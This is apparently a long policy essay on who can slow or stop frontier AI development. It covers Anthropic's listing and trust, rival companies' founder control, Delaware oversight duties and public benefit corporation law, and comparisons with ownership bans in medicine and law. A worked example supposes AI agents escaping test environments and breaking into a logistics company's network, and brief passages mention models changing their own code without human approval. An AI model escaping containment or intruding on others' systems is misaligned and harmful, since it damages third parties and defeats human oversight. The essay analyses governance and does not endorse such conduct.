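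Amodei promised more than this on the day of the listing. He said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant delays to individual models and the prospectus described a general slowdown. The company has delayed individual models before, as its spokesperson's account of a postponed training run showed. But if Amodei changes his mind, Kaplan has much weaker grounds for objecting under version 3.0 than he had under the old policy.

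*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay in a personal newsletter, considered whether Anthropic's scaling policy, its customers, the partners who finance its computing, its public shareholders or its trust could delay its next training run. The author ruled out the first four and thought the trust's power depended on the terms of the prospectus. Those terms let the trust replace the directors who would have to order a stop, but don't let it order one itself. That may be enough in a dispute that lasts months, but it would be of little use if an agent were loose in someone else's network and had to be stopped within hours.

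### Accountability or insulation

Anthropic says it designed the trust to "supply our directors with the requisite accountability" for balancing profit against the public benefit. The reasoning is sound as far as the directors go. In most public benefit corporations, shareholders decide whether directors keep their seats, but Anthropic's trustees, who own no shares, could vote out a director who approved a reckless launch.

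Few parties can hold the trustees to account. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trust is supposed to balance these parties' interests against everyone else's. No licensing body or regulator can penalise Shah or Bernanke for leaving a careless board in place. By contrast, two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's Foundation.

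A Los Angeles Times columnist objected in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have "zero voice" and would have to trust seven founders to do right by humanity. Someone worried mainly about dangerous models might reply that silencing shareholders is the purpose of the structure, but the same rules would also silence shareholders who want a slower release. Shareholders do sometimes push for caution. The Straits Times noted that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings.

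The founders are also investors. After the offering, each still held about 240 million shares and stock options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and each had sold about $280 million worth. They have pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a rising share price. But a founder who believes the donations will save lives still has a sincere reason to want the price to rise, and may find it easier to act on that reason than on greed.

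The company's stated purpose also does little to constrain the founders. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider some of their safeguards.

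Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times, citing the rules that restrict what a company may say while it is going public. In its filing, Anthropic argues for the structure, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warning investors that it may make decisions that hurt its financial results. The company has also restricted or delayed products for safety reasons. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was especially good at hacking, and chose not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

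Anthropic's decision to limit sales of Mythos Preview is better evidence of good stewardship than its decision to skip image generators, because Mythos Preview was a finished product that it could have sold more of. Skipping image generators also saved scarce computing for products that may have earned more. Both decisions support the founders' claim to be good stewards, but they don't test the governance structure, because nobody had to overrule the founders.

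### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI

Founders control most of Anthropic's large rivals too, usually with fewer restraints. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of Anthropic's design to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and to the New York Times, whose controlling family elects most of its directors through a special class of shares.

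At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot remove him even if they all vote together. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, where he is chief executive. SpaceX's own listing in June concentrated power in Musk, as The Straits Times observed, while Anthropic's plan spreads power among seven people. In 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Neither is Alphabet's chief executive, so they could dismiss the person who runs the company without giving up anything themselves.

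Microsoft is the exception. Each of its shares carries one vote, and no holder comes close to a majority. Ordinary investors, mostly large funds, elect the board, which can dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Of the four companies' investors, Microsoft's could most easily punish a chief executive for holding a model back, or for releasing one that caused a disaster.

The companies' published 2025 safety policies assigned decisions about dangerous models to managers but rarely named them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* left the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* referred plans for handling a dangerous model to internal councils. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The *Risk Management Framework* of xAI (now SpaceXAI) said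 the company intended to appoint an owner for each main risk, such as loss of control.

None of these policies gave the final decision to anyone the chief executive could not overrule. A worried manager at Alphabet or Microsoft could at least hope that the board would act against the chief executive. At Meta or SpaceXAI, the manager would be appealing to a board whose members Zuckerberg or Musk can vote out at board elections.

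### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review, measured how much these documents commit the companies to. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria included a named owner for each important risk and set rules for deciding whether to proceed or stop.

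The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The reviewers calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it matched the best practice already adopted by any of the twelve on each point. Impossible demands therefore cannot fully explain the low scores. Hardly any of the companies specified the level of capability at which they would pause development.

The reviewers graded documents, so a company that was careful in practice but had a vague policy would score badly. Anthropic rewrote its policy about two months later. A high score for naming risk owners would not prove much, since the chief executive might still be able to overrule or dismiss any of them.

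## What do directors and officers owe, and to whom?

Most developers' safety policies give executives and directors the final decision, so their legal duties matter. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors and officers owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In that role, they owe no duties to the people a dangerous model might harm. A board may give up a great deal of profit for safety. If it doesn't, shareholders can hold the directors liable only in extreme cases, and even then the directors rarely pay.

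### Care, loyalty and business judgment

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, describes two main duties under Delaware law, care and loyalty. The duty of care concerns how directors make decisions. They must first inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", a Delaware standard quoted in Petrin (2026), *AI Accountability from the Outside In*. Courts generally find a breach only when directors have been grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own and to act in good faith. A director breaches it by steering a contract to a firm she secretly owns. The breach that matters most for safety is deliberately failing to do something she knows is her job.

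Directors' main protection is the business judgment rule. If they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the outcome and act in good faith, a judge will not ask whether they decided wisely. Suppose a board learns that a finished model could earn $2 billion in its first quarter but might help attackers break into hospitals. The directors study the evidence and hold the model back for six months. A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose, because the directors could answer that a disaster would have cost the company more. The rule would usually protect them too if they studied the evidence and released the model, because the judge doesn't weigh harm to patients against revenue.

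The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but a board that never considered a danger made no decision about it. Shareholders who sue over a safety failure therefore usually argue that the directors weren't paying attention. Lawyers call this a claim for breach of the duty of oversight.

### The oversight cases

The duty goes back to Caremark International, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million in the 1990s after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The directors settled in 1996 without paying anything, and the company promised to supervise its staff more closely. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim was weak and approved the settlement, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning of wrongdoing. He called such claims "possibly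 the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win, and a Delaware judge still repeated the line 25 years later, according to Mondaq (2021).

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by customers who were running a fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' suit because the bank had a working compliance programme that reported to the board. Under the test the court set, which judges still use, shareholders must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored its warnings, which lawyers call a red-flags claim. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, so directors who try in good faith to oversee the company are not liable under this test, even if they do it badly. Goodwin's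 *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains bad faith as directors being "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs" or ignoring the red flags in front of them.

For years, courts let hardly any plaintiffs proceed with such a case. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), an opinion about Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream. Blue Bell's plants had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of listeria until February 2015, after the company had begun a recall. Three people died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders.

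A lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had food-safety controls, even if they worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because none of those controls operated at board level. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report on it. The court said that a board must, at minimum, "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system of its own, as quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019). The parties later settled.

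Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. None of the board's five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. According to the complaint, the audit committee, which handled general risk, never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. Zurn allowed both kinds of claim to proceed. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) links the claim that the directors had no oversight system to the period before the first crash, and the claim that they ignored red flags to the period between the two crashes.

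The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. Press reports at the time said their insurers would pay. The money was for Boeing, not the families. Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their loved ones were the primary victims, but wrote that corporate law recognises "another set of victims", the company and its stockholders. The case before her concerned only the company's and stockholders' losses from the crashes.

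In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers. McDonald's shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring warnings about widespread sexual harassment. Fairhurst argued that only directors owed the duty, but Laster held that officers owe it too, for matters within their own area (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). Five weeks later, Laster dismissed the case. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that he found no valid claim against the directors, so the decision whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst belonged to the board and not the shareholders.

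The head of safety described earlier can warn about a launch but cannot stop it. If she is an officer, the McDonald's ruling requires her to pass serious warnings upward, and the company could sue her for burying them. The ruling does not give her the power to act on the warnings herself.

One oversight case reached trial in July 2025, an $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders against its directors and officers. It was perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company, according to an entry in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Duty of Oversight*. The parties settled on the second day. No court ordered a director to pay damages in any of these cases.

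### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have a balancing duty under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. These directors can justify holding back a model on the grounds that doing so protects other people, whereas directors of an ordinary company need some argument that caution serves shareholders in the long run.

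Enforcing the balance is much harder. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any deliberate choice between speed and safety would meet this standard. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest for this purpose, so a founder of Anthropic counts as disinterested unless something else compromises the decision.

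The subchapter also expressly states that a director owes no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If a model helps someone poison a town's water, the directors should have weighed the residents' interests, but the residents, as outsiders, cannot sue them for failing to do so.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. Together, those suing must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, 2 per cent would be $35 billion, so its listing opened these suits to modest pension funds. OpenAI is still private, so the 2 per cent minimum applies. Microsoft and SoftBank each hold enough to sue, but a small investor would need to join with others. Open Casebook notes that ordinary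 derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, have no minimum holding. A shareholder with a single share could therefore bring an oversight claim against either company's directors, provided the claim did not depend on the balancing duty.

OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. Apart from the Foundation and the two attorneys general, those same shareholders are best placed to enforce the rule.

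In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that the benefit corporation has the opposite of its intended effect at OpenAI. He says Delaware designed the form for businesses that wanted to add a social purpose, so it protects directors who depart from profit to serve that purpose. Because OpenAI began with its mission, the same rules now protect directors who put profit first. He adds that a goal as broad as benefiting humanity gives a court no standard for judging how directors balance competing interests. The mission-only rule partly answers these objections, but proving a director's motives would remain a problem.

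### Who bears the cost

Three arrangements usually protect directors from having to pay personally. The first is the exculpation clause, a charter term that frees directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies extend this to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring for themselves, not for claims on the company's behalf. The *Stone* court treated oversight as a matter of loyalty, which made oversight claims harder to prove. But Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* points out that a charter cannot excuse a director once shareholders have proved such a claim.

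Section 365 widens the protection for directors of public benefit corporations. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance competing interests as the section requires, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity, unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders who win such a case may get a court order but will rarely get money from a director.

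Indemnity is the company's promise to cover a director's or officer's costs. When an outsider sues, the company can pay for lawyers, settlements and judgments, provided the person acted in good faith. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, it can generally pay only the legal expenses, because it would otherwise be paying the settlement or judgment to itself. Insurance can cover those payments, and Delaware lets a company buy it even for losses the company could not indemnify. Policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a court has finally ruled that it occurred. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle before such a ruling, which could cost the directors their own money and leave the shareholders' lawyers with nobody able to pay.

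Directors still lose time and reputation, and sometimes their posts. Boeing's board removed Dennis Muilenburg as chairman in October 2019, and he left the company that December. The shareholders also challenged the terms of his retirement, but Zurn dismissed that claim.

### Getting the evidence

Shareholders who suspect a failure of oversight usually begin by demanding the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Missing records can help their case. According to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), the Boeing court thought it reasonable to infer that if the documents a company hands over contain no evidence in the directors' defence, no such evidence exists.

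In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which narrowed the records that shareholders can demand from a company. They can now generally obtain only formal documents, such as minutes and the materials that directors received for their meetings. If a listed company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. The change protects officers more than it protects a board accused of having no oversight system. The formal record will show that the system was missing, but the best evidence of what a head of research knew is likely to be in messages that never reached the board.

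The bill also protects deals between a company and its controlling shareholders if independent directors or shareholders approve them properly, but that protection has little to do with testing a model. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the challenged parts of the law, including its retroactive effect, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026). Bell and colleagues' *Open for Business* connects the ruling to concern in Delaware that companies will move their incorporation to other states. That concern gives the state little reason to make directors easier to sue.

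### A worked example

Suppose a listed AI developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation with seven directors. In March, May and June, the head of safety sends the board memos warning that AI agents have escaped from test environments. The board's minutes cover revenue, chip supplies and the next launch, but not the memos. In July, some agents break into a logistics company's network and cause $40 million of damage. The developer compensates the company and loses a further $260 million to repairs and cancelled contracts.

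| Who sues | For what | What they must prove | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logistics company | The developer's negligence | The developer owed it a duty of care, acted unreasonably and caused the damage | The logistics company, up to $40 million |
| A shareholder, on the developer's behalf | The directors' failure of oversight | The directors knew about the warnings and deliberately did nothing, and this caused the developer's losses | The developer, up to $300 million |
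| Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock | The directors' failure to balance safety against profit | The decision was uninformed or conflicted, or no sensible person would have approved it | Probably nobody, though a judge could order a change |
| Investors who bought shares before the attack | Securities fraud | Executives knowingly or recklessly misled them about safety, and they lost money when the truth came out | Those investors |

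The logistics company has the simplest claim, but that claim is against the developer. It might also sue an executive who personally ordered a reckless test, though the developer would probably pay on her behalf if she had acted in good faith. It cannot sue the directors for breaching their fiduciary duties. If the damage made the developer insolvent, its creditors could pursue the developer's claims against the directors, but by then they would be competing for whatever the insurance paid.

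The shareholder must meet more requirements before her suit can proceed. She must have owned her shares when the directors failed to act, so somebody who first bought Anthropic stock at its listing could not bring a derivative suit over the test breaches earlier that year. She must also persuade the judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. With seven directors, she needs to show that at least four face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to those who do. If three of this developer's directors joined in late June, she must show this for all four of the others. In *Marchand*, the plaintiff needed eight compromised directors and the lower court found only seven. The Supreme Court let the case proceed after finding that an eighth, who owed his career to the chief executive's family, was also compromised.

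The memos show that the board had some way to receive warnings, so she would struggle to prove that it had no system at all. Her better claim is that the directors saw the red flags in the memos and consciously ignored them. The minutes support that claim because they record no discussion of the memos, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case must draw reasonable inferences in her favour. At trial, though, the directors could testify that they discussed the memos informally and trusted the chief executive to fix the problem. If the judge believed them, the judge might find that they were careless, but not that they acted in bad faith.

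The directors would also argue that escaping agents are a business risk. In 2020, hackers used SolarWinds' software to enter its customers' networks, and Delaware's courts dismissed the shareholders' oversight claims because the complaint did not show bad faith. According to Stanford Law School, judges have not imposed oversight liability for pure business risk unless directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law. An agent entering another company's network without permission looks more like a breach of the law than a business risk. But hacking offences usually require intent, and Petrin warns that an AI system can cause harm without any person having the required state of mind.

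The case would most likely settle. If the insurers paid $100 million, the money would go to the developer, less the shareholder's lawyers' fees. The logistics company would get none of it, and the directors would probably pay nothing themselves. If the agents had entered the network and left without costing the developer anything, the shareholder would have had no loss to recover, no matter how close the agents came to causing a disaster.

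### How far the duties reach AI safety

By May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Several writers expect *Marchand*, the Blue Bell ice-cream case, to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that a board may be in the same position as Blue Bell's if its business depends on AI agents and it has no system for hearing about their risks. That seems right for a frontier developer, since its models are nearly all it sells. Stanford Law School is more cautious, noting that *Marchand* involved physical danger and established regulation, and that Delaware's judges have not automatically treated software risks in the same way.

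Its example of a strong case concerns systems that improve themselves. A company may switch off permanent logs to save money or let a model deploy its own code changes without human approval. Managers can then no longer trace what the system did and have nothing to report to the board. Shareholders could plausibly plead bad faith if directors had learned in advance that a design would do this and approved it anyway, but the case would be much weaker if nobody had told them. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) likewise concludes that AI does not turn the duty of oversight into liability for negligence, though directors still owe that duty when they delegate work to an AI system.

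Lawsuits by outsiders may make oversight claims easier to prove. Petrin argues that other boards learn what to watch for from each successful claim over harm from AI. After a US jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms, the Harvard professor John Coates asked what the companies' directors would do with that fact. The same reasoning applies to escaping agents. In early 2026, a developer's directors could have said they had not foreseen an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would be much harder for them to say so after that summer's breaches and California's suit against OpenAI.

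Petrin nevertheless expects AI to make managers' personal fault less important. As systems act more independently, he would hold the company liable for unsafe AI without first finding an individual at fault, and would judge managers mainly on whether they built sound controls. This would make it easier for the logistics company to recover its money, but would do little to make an executive hesitate before restarting a dangerous test. People will still make that kind of decision for as long as developers leave it to them.

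Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed in Fortune (2026) that judges examine how the individuals responsible for safety make their decisions. Under his "social business judgment standard", developers would set safety policies with documented expert input and named decision-makers, hold senior officers accountable when a model passes a danger threshold, and report to an independent board committee. Courts have some practice at this kind of review because they already examine whether directors took the sale of a company seriously. The proposal doesn't specify who could sue. If only shareholders could, outsiders would still depend on them to act.

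Freeing directors from investors also carries a risk. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found only two companies whose mission guardians were fully insulated from investors, OpenAI and Unilever's ice-cream subsidiary Ben & Jerry's. They argue that both sets of guardians harmed investors and defeated their own aims. Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end its sales in Israel in 2021, and Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell there permanently. At OpenAI, the attempt to dismiss Altman ended with safety-minded researchers leaving to found competitors. Two cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI is a poor test of directors who act for safety because WilmerHale found that product safety did not prompt the dismissal. Fried and Reiter expect future companies to let a supermajority of investors dismiss such guardians,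 as Anthropic originally did.

Goldblatt doubts that corporate form decides much either way. He compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI, which has the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist, whereas Anthropic did, at great commercial risk. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". The dispute was with a government, not investors, so it is limited evidence about commercial pressure. But his explanation fits the law, because the business judgment rule left Anthropic's leaders about as free to refuse the demands as to agree to them.

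## How do medicine and law keep investors out of professional decisions?

Company law leaves a developer's leaders free to put safety first but seldom requires them to. Most American states go further in medicine and law, restricting outsiders from owning a medical practice or law firm, or from directing the judgement of the professionals in it. In medicine, investors have regained much of that control by contract, and a similar rule for frontier developers would face the same problem. Researchers have linked private equity ownership to worse care in hospitals and nursing homes, but that is not evidence that the restrictions work.

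### The ban in medicine

The ban on the corporate practice of medicine stops companies without a medical licence from employing doctors or controlling their clinical decisions. More than 30 states have some version of it, though patient advocates say many of these laws are weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newport Beach doctor's fight against hedge fund highlights new California healthcare law* (2026). State rules also vary considerably. Colorado generally requires physicians to hold a majority stake in a practice, whereas Arizona lets health professionals work through almost any kind of business, according to Legal 500's *Medical And Med Spa MSOs Across The West* (2026).

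The ban exists mainly to keep doctors loyal to their patients. A company that employs a doctor can dismiss her, and a doctor who fears dismissal may skip a test that her patient needs. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California's Ban* (2026) argues that the ban protects this loyalty and shields patients from commercial exploitation. Doctors have also trained for these decisions, and unlike investors, they have licences that a medical board can take away.

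The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025), in force since January 2026, lists the decisions that private equity groups and hedge funds must leave to doctors and dentists. Some are clinical, such as which tests a patient needs, when to refer her to a specialist and how many patients a doctor sees in a day. The list also covers matters that look like ordinary business, including controlling medical records, hiring or dismissing doctors on the basis of clinical competence, setting the terms of contracts with insurers, deciding how to bill for treatment and approving the choice of equipment. It makes sense to include these because an investor who may not forbid a scan could still prevent it by refusing to buy the scanner. Investors may still advise on these business matters if a doctor has the final say.

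### How contracts give control back

Investors usually comply by splitting the business in two. A doctor owns the practice that treats patients, which lawyers call a "friendly" professional corporation. The investors own a management company that charges the practice for services such as billing, payroll and marketing. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement* (2026) says this structure is widely accepted, even in states that enforce the ban. The arrangement has helped investors expand in medicine. The American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* cites a count of 484 private equity firms investing in physician practices in 2021, up from 75 in 2012.

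The contracts between the two companies determine who is in charge. Carbon Health, which ran 54 clinics in California, is the best-documented example. The state's complaint alleged that the management company had "complete authority" over hiring, dismissing and paying clinicians, and could veto the practices' routine decisions, according to Mondaq's *California AG's Carbon Health Settlement Raises The Stakes For MSO-PC Structures*. DLA Piper adds that the practices could borrow only from the management company, at above-market rates, and had to pledge their assets as security.

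The most powerful term let the management company, in certain circumstances, replace the doctor who owned the clinics with another doctor of its choosing. Although she was the legal owner, she risked losing the practice if she tried to replace the management company.

In June 2026 Carbon Health agreed to restructure and pay $4.4 million. Its co-founder and former chief executive, Eren Bali, agreed to pay $100,000 personally, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces First-of-Its-Kind Settlement with Carbon Health* (2026). Neither admitted liability, and no judge ruled on whether the contracts were lawful. Foley & Lardner, the law firm that negotiated for Carbon Health, wrote in *California Attorney General Escalates Attack on PC-MSO Model* that a court might have reached a different result.

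A pending appeal, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, raises the harder question of whether a right to replace the doctor breaks the ban even if nobody uses it. The trial court ruled against the management company, and the attorney general agrees with that part of its ruling. The law firm Benesch says no court has directly decided the point. The California Medical Association wants judges to look at each arrangement on its facts, because some help doctors run their practices.

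The attorney general has the better argument on incentives. Investors don't need to give a doctor orders if she knows they can replace her at any time. A head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss at short notice is in the same position.

In May, California also settled with Aspen Dental, which manages dental practices. The company paid $2 million in penalties and $300,000 to consumers. It may no longer set clinicians' pay, direct their schedules or charge the practices a share of revenue. A fee that rises with revenue gives a management company a reason to push for more treatment.

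### The new statutes and their first test

Senate Bill 351 voids contract terms that give investors the reserved decisions. It also forbids management contracts that stop doctors from competing with the practice after they leave or from criticising its quality of care. The attorney general can enforce it in court. But the bill binds only private equity groups and hedge funds, and its definitions exclude hospitals. A second 2025 law, AB 1415, generally requires 90 days' notice to a state office before certain investor deals, according to PublicCEO's *Carbon Health Settlement Adds to California's Growing Scrutiny* (2026).

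Oregon's Senate Bill 951 (2025) targets management companies of every kind. As amended by the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025), it generally bars a management company and its staff from owning a majority of a practice they manage, voting its shares on someone else's behalf or exercising "de facto control" that affects care. Having the final say over hiring, staffing levels or clinical standards counts as control. Doctors who lose money because of a breach can sue without waiting for the state to act. The rules have applied to new arrangements since January 2026 and will apply to older ones from 2029.

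The law still has a gap, because it lets a management company restrict what happens to a doctor's shares if the practice breaches the management contract. If the contract sets a budget and the doctor overspends it to keep a second nurse on the night shift, the investors may then have a way to remove her. She could argue that the budget was itself unlawful control, but she would have to prove it in court.

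The first lawsuit under the law concerned emergency departments run by PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system. Eugene Emergency Physicians had staffed the departments since 1991. In early 2026 PeaceHealth decided to replace the group with ApolloMD, a national company. ApolloMD's chief executive said a new local company, wholly owned by one doctor, would make the clinical decisions while ApolloMD provided administrative support, according to KLCC's *Lane County physicians sue to block PeaceHealth deal with staffing company* (2026). Eugene Emergency Physicians sued, arguing that ApolloMD would really be in control.

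Olgin (2026) reported in *In Oregon, doctors win fight to stop corporate control of practices* that the judge asked whether the arrangement was "a shell game". PeaceHealth dropped ApolloMD before he could rule. PeaceHealth began negotiating a three-year contract with the local group for two of the three departments, according to OPB's *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan* (2026).

Supporters call this proof that the law works, but the law was not the only pressure on PeaceHealth. All 41 doctors and physician assistants at its Springfield emergency department had pledged not to work with ApolloMD, and a hospital can't easily replace a whole department by June. Staff do not always use this kind of leverage in favour of caution. OpenAI's staff used it in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back.

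Individual doctors have much less leverage. One of the Eugene doctors told Olgin that if he complained loudly enough at ApolloMD, "they can just stop giving you shifts". Steve Abelowitz, a Californian paediatrician, alleges in a lawsuit that investors dismissed him in 2024 from the practice he had founded because he objected to cost-cutting that endangered children. His case has not been decided.

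Several legislatures are considering the same approach. A Vermont law took effect in July 2026, and in September six members of Congress introduced a federal bill modelled on Oregon's law, according to Mondaq's *Under New Management?*. Similar bills have recently failed in five other states, including Washington and North Carolina. The doctors who support such laws also have a commercial interest in them. The California Medical Association and the California Dental Association sponsored Senate Bill 351, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Keeping investors out protects their members from competitors as well as from bad employers.

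### Lawyers and Rule 5.4

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 is stricter about ownership. It binds lawyers only where a state adopts it, but nearly every state has adopted some version. Lawyers may not share legal fees with nonlawyers, with a few exceptions, or form a partnership with them to practise law. They also may not practise in a for-profit firm if a nonlawyer owns any part of it, serves as a director or can direct their professional judgement. A separate clause forbids lawyers to take instructions on how to conduct a case from anyone who pays for the client's lawyer, such as an insurer.

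Arizona's Supreme Court abolished its rule against outside ownership of law firms from January 2021. Outsiders may now own a law firm there if the firm obtains a licence and appoints a compliance lawyer, who answers for its ethical conduct. By 2025 the state had licensed more than 100 such firms, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. In *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues at Stanford studied the early entrants in Arizona and in Utah, which had begun a similar experiment. They found no sign of substantial harm to consumers.

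This is modest evidence against strict ownership bans. Complaints cover only the harm that clients notice, and a client whose lawyer settled too early to please an investor may never find out. Arizona also kept some protection when it opened ownership, because each firm still has a named lawyer who could lose their licence. Its experience suggests that a state can let investors own firms and still hold a professional responsible, at least when the possible harm is a badly handled lawsuit.

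### Does ownership affect safety?

The best evidence is what happened to patients after private equity firms bought the institutions that treated them. In the leading hospital study, *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition* (2023), Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song compared about 660,000 stays by Medicare patients at 51 acquired hospitals with about 4.2 million at 259 similar hospitals that private equity had not bought. They followed each hospital from three years before the purchase to three years after.

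Complications that hospitals can often prevent, such as falls and infections, rose by 25 per cent at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, or 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins, rose by 38 per cent even though the hospitals placed fewer lines. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the acquired hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere. The difference in deaths had disappeared by thirty days after discharge.

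Kannan and colleagues found more serious harm in a 2025 study of emergency departments. After private equity firms bought hospitals, deaths in their emergency departments rose by about 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13 per cent, relative to comparable hospitals. The acquired hospitals also cut spending on emergency staff's salaries, which may help explain the increase.

The nursing home evidence addresses a different problem, which is that sicker and healthier people may choose different homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied short-stay Medicare patients. They used the distance from each patient's home to the nearest nursing home owned by private equity as a rough substitute for random assignment, since people tend to choose a nearby one. For patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a private equity nursing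 home raised the risk of death by about 11 per cent, and nurse staffing also fell.

Other results are more favorable to investors. Marcelo Cerullo and colleagues found in 2022 that deaths among heart attack patients fell by about one percentage point at hospitals that private equity had bought, with no clear change for four other conditions. Hannon (2026), in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger*, argues that the evidence tying private equity to higher health costs is weak, but her argument does not address the safety findings.

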